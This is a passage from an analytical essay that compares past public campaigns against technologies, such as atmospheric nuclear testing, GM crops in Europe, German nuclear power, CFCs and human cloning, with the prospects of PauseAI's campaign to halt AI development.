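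Polls found that about 80% of Americans favoured the treaty by the time of the vote. But President Kennedy and a citizens' committee had spent the summer promoting it, so some of that support resulted from his decision and can't have caused it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments badly. The Kroc Institute credits protest with the end of atmospheric testing, and Graham calls the treaty a "partial success". Harrison didn't give an estimate for this case. Public alarm probably explains why governments treated fallout as an urgent problem, but it explains less well why they agreed in 1963 and not in 1958.

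Meyer notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because the weapons laboratories moved testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The United States stopped testing only in 1992, after Congress cut off funding.

The treaty ended the part of nuclear testing that parents feared but did not limit the arms race. Meyer thinks arms control has usually worked this way. Once officials seem to be dealing with a problem, getting people to march about it becomes much harder, so a modest agreement can protect a weapons programme from its critics.

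### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1990s, American companies were planting the first genetically modified (GM) crops and expected to sell them in Europe. Few Europeans had thought about GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

GM crops had not hurt anyone, but two events that had nothing to do with GM food made people less willing to trust experts who tampered with animals and crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef infected with "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers started writing about "Frankenfoods".

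Environmental groups, consumer associations, farmers and religious organisations campaigned to get GM food out of the shops and GM crops out of the fields. None of their demonstrations seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, but small groups got a lot of press coverage, for instance by protesting naked at a world food summit. Their chief opponent was Monsanto, then worth more than $25 billion, which spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

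Campaigners pressured supermarkets, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 the major chains removed GM ingredients from their own products. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999 five of the fifteen member states announced they would block new approvals, which was enough to prevent them under EU voting rules. The EU approved no new GM crop until 2004. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

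Harrison puts the contribution of protest at 30 to 50 points, which is one of his highest estimates and the one he researched most thoroughly. American farmers adopted the same crops from the same companies with little public resistance, which supports his view that European opinion made a difference.

The campaign also had advantages that had little to do with its size. GM food was barely cheaper and tasted no better, so shoppers gave up little by avoiding it. Green parties were in government in France and Germany. And the protesters needed only a few governments to say no, which is much easier than getting every government to pass a new law.

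Even this victory was limited to what Europeans grew and ate directly. The EU still imports large quantities of GM soya for animal feed.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germans had been protesting against nuclear power since the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of those protests. In 1998 the Greens entered government with the Social Democrats, and the two parties passed a law to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government let the reactors run for years longer, a defeat for a large, experienced movement with its own party. The extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies.

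On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The next day about 60,000 Germans formed a human chain near a reactor outside Stuttgart, in a protest planned weeks earlier. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. On 26 March around 250,000 people, or about 0.3% of the population, marched in four cities, by the organisers' count. The next day Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and a Green politician went on to become its premier.

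At the end of June, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. The energy companies sued, and one of them, Vattenfall, asked for €4.7 billion in compensation. The government kept to the plan even after Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared, though it delayed the last closures by a few months, until April 2023.

Neither Fukushima nor the anti-nuclear movement fully explains Germany's decision. France and Britain kept their reactors despite the same television coverage, and the movement had failed the year before. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said the accident had changed her mind, and she may have meant it. But she was also about to face voters in a state where the Greens were strong. Harrison puts the contribution of protest at 10 to 30 points. This may be too low if it leaves out the forty years of campaigning that had created the Greens and produced the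 earlier phase-out law.

Germany is the best historical support for PauseAI's plan to have an organisation ready when a disaster comes, but the German organisation had existed for decades and already had seats in parliament.

### CFCs, human cloning and climate change

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States banned most CFC sprays a few years later. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it in 1990, after a consumer boycott had helped change the British aerosol industry's position.

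Manufacturers could replace CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a treaty because it expected to profit from the substitutes. Governments also didn't need to trust each other much. According to Harrison, the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from fewer skin cancers by following the protocol alone, at a cost of $21 billion. He gives protest 5 to 25 points for the early national bans and only 1 to 10 for the international rules, where he thinks scientists advising the American government mattered more.

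Governments restrained human cloning with even less help from the public. Less than two weeks after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, President Clinton banned the use of federal money for cloning people. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998, and many others passed their own. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans disapproved of human cloning, but hardly anybody marched against it, partly because it had so few backers. Not many people wanted a clone, no large company planned to sell one, and Dolly had been the only success in 277 attempts. The United States has never passed a federal ban, and there is still no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby.

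By contrast, almost everyone has heard of climate change, and when Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries, 89% wanted their governments to do more about it. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

The movement has still achieved something. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, and Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion's protests brought forward the government's promise to reach net zero by one to three years. His estimate for the British policy changes of 2019, 40 to 70 points, is the highest he gives. But those changes were mostly new targets, which are easier to win than actual reductions. Even people who want emissions to fall depend every day on fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy.

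### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts these cases by two questions. "Aroused" means that many people acted on their opinion, for example by marching, boycotting, signing petitions or voting on the issue.

| | Governments or companies restrained the technology | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Public aroused** | Atmospheric nuclear tests, GM crops in Europe, German nuclear power, CFCs | Nuclear weapons production (during the freeze campaign), fossil fuels |
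| **Public not aroused** | Human cloning | GM crops in the United States, underground nuclear tests (for two decades after 1963) |

Governments have restrained human cloning without a mass movement, and the nuclear freeze and climate campaigns show that a mass movement can fail even when most people agree with it. Public pressure is therefore generally neither necessary nor sufficient to restrain a technology. Awareness alone is not sufficient either, since nearly everyone knew about nuclear weapons in 1983 and knows about climate change now.

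This doesn't settle whether restraining AI would require a mobilized public. Cloning had almost no defenders, so governments gave up very little by banning it. No technology in the table that was backed by a rich industry or a military was restrained while the public stayed quiet. That fits the campaigners' view that they need the public because so much money and power are at stake, but there are too few cases to establish it.

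Some of the cases in the top row would also be classified differently under another definition of success, so four wins out of six is not a reliable estimate of how often an aroused public wins. The freeze campaign would count as a success if judged by the arsenals of 1992, and the 1963 treaty would count as a failure if the goal was to end all nuclear testing.

The cases are not a random sample either. Harrison looked for technologies that protesters might have helped to restrain, and people forget most campaigns that fail early, so the sample could make protest look stronger than it is. One of his readers suggested that people also forget campaigns that succeed, because a cancelled technology soon looks as if it had never had a chance. That could make protest look weaker than it is. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, may be an example of a forgotten success. The American government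 had spent over $1 billion on it when the Senate cut off the money in 1971. More than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it, but its costs were also rising fast and its engineers had run into serious problems.

### How AI compares

When Harrison published his estimates in 2023, a reader objected that none of these industries would have spent tens of billions of dollars to defend itself. Harrison answered that the German energy companies had €73 billion at stake. He also noted that biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and he thought AI companies were spending less.

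That comparison is out of date. The biotechnology companies' $140 million was about $23 million a year, while AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections alone. Prices have risen since 2003, and some of the $79 million came from the side that wanted more regulation, but that figure excludes ordinary lobbying. A halt would also threaten AI companies more than losing the European market threatened Monsanto, which could still sell seeds to Americans.

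Governments have sometimes given up things of military value after protests. Sweden was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon in the late 1950s but had abandoned the programme by 1968. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The country inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had given them up by 1995. Harrison credits protest with 1 to 15 points in Sweden and 5 to 15 in Kazakhstan.

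But neither Sweden nor Kazakhstan was leading an arms race. Swedish leaders doubted that a few bombs would deter anyone, and Kazakhstan got American money and technical help to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric tests when they could test underground instead. In these cases, the public never made a leading power give up a weapon it considered decisive while a rival kept working on one. American and Chinese leaders who see superintelligence as that kind of weapon would be much harder to persuade.

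Earlier campaigns opposed technologies that had substitutes. German power stations could burn more coal and gas, refrigerator makers could use other gases, and a shopper in Manchester in 1999 could avoid GM food by buying different biscuits. A halt to training new AI models would let Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, keep the chatbot she already uses at work, so she might lose little at first. The companies would lose far more, because they have no safe substitute for superintelligence to sell. The public would also feel it was giving up more each year if people came to believe that the models never trained would have cured diseases.

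Visible harm, such as fallout in children's teeth, the ozone hole and Fukushima, helped most of these campaigns. The GM protesters succeeded without it. They rarely argued about how likely harm was, and instead objected to arrogant companies forcing something unnatural on people who hadn't asked for it. Campaigners could make a similar complaint about AI companies, and they can already cite the Hugging Face break-in, which is closer to a real accident than anything the GM protesters had.

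A halt would also need the agreement of more governments than most of these campaigns did. Germany could close its reactors alone, and five countries could block GM crops for the whole EU. Supporters of these decisions got most of what they wanted even though other countries kept using nuclear power and growing GM crops. But a superintelligence built in China would endanger Americans as much as one built in California. The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest match in this respect, because it needed two rival governments to stop at the same time. It had the largest movement of the American campaigns described here and still didn't get its treaty.

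These examples could all be misleading, because people had used nuclear weapons, CFCs and GM crops before anyone restricted them. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, the first one could kill everyone, so governments would have to stop it before it was built.

Harrison's closest example of that is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to test the equipment with a balloon over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter demanding that the researchers stop. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. Harrison gives the protest, which had no mass movement behind it, 30 to 60 points.

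But Harvard wasn't selling a product, and it had a reputation to protect. Harrison takes this as a sign that protest works best while a technology is young and universities still control it. He suggests that for AI, that would have been the 2010s.

Campaigns that start later have usually taken a long time. The test ban came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, and the United States did not stop testing altogether for another twenty-nine. Germany closed its last reactor about half a century after the first big protests. The GM campaign was the fastest. Its moratorium came little more than three years after the mad cow announcement, but activists had been working on the issue since the 1980s. PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass within two or three years.
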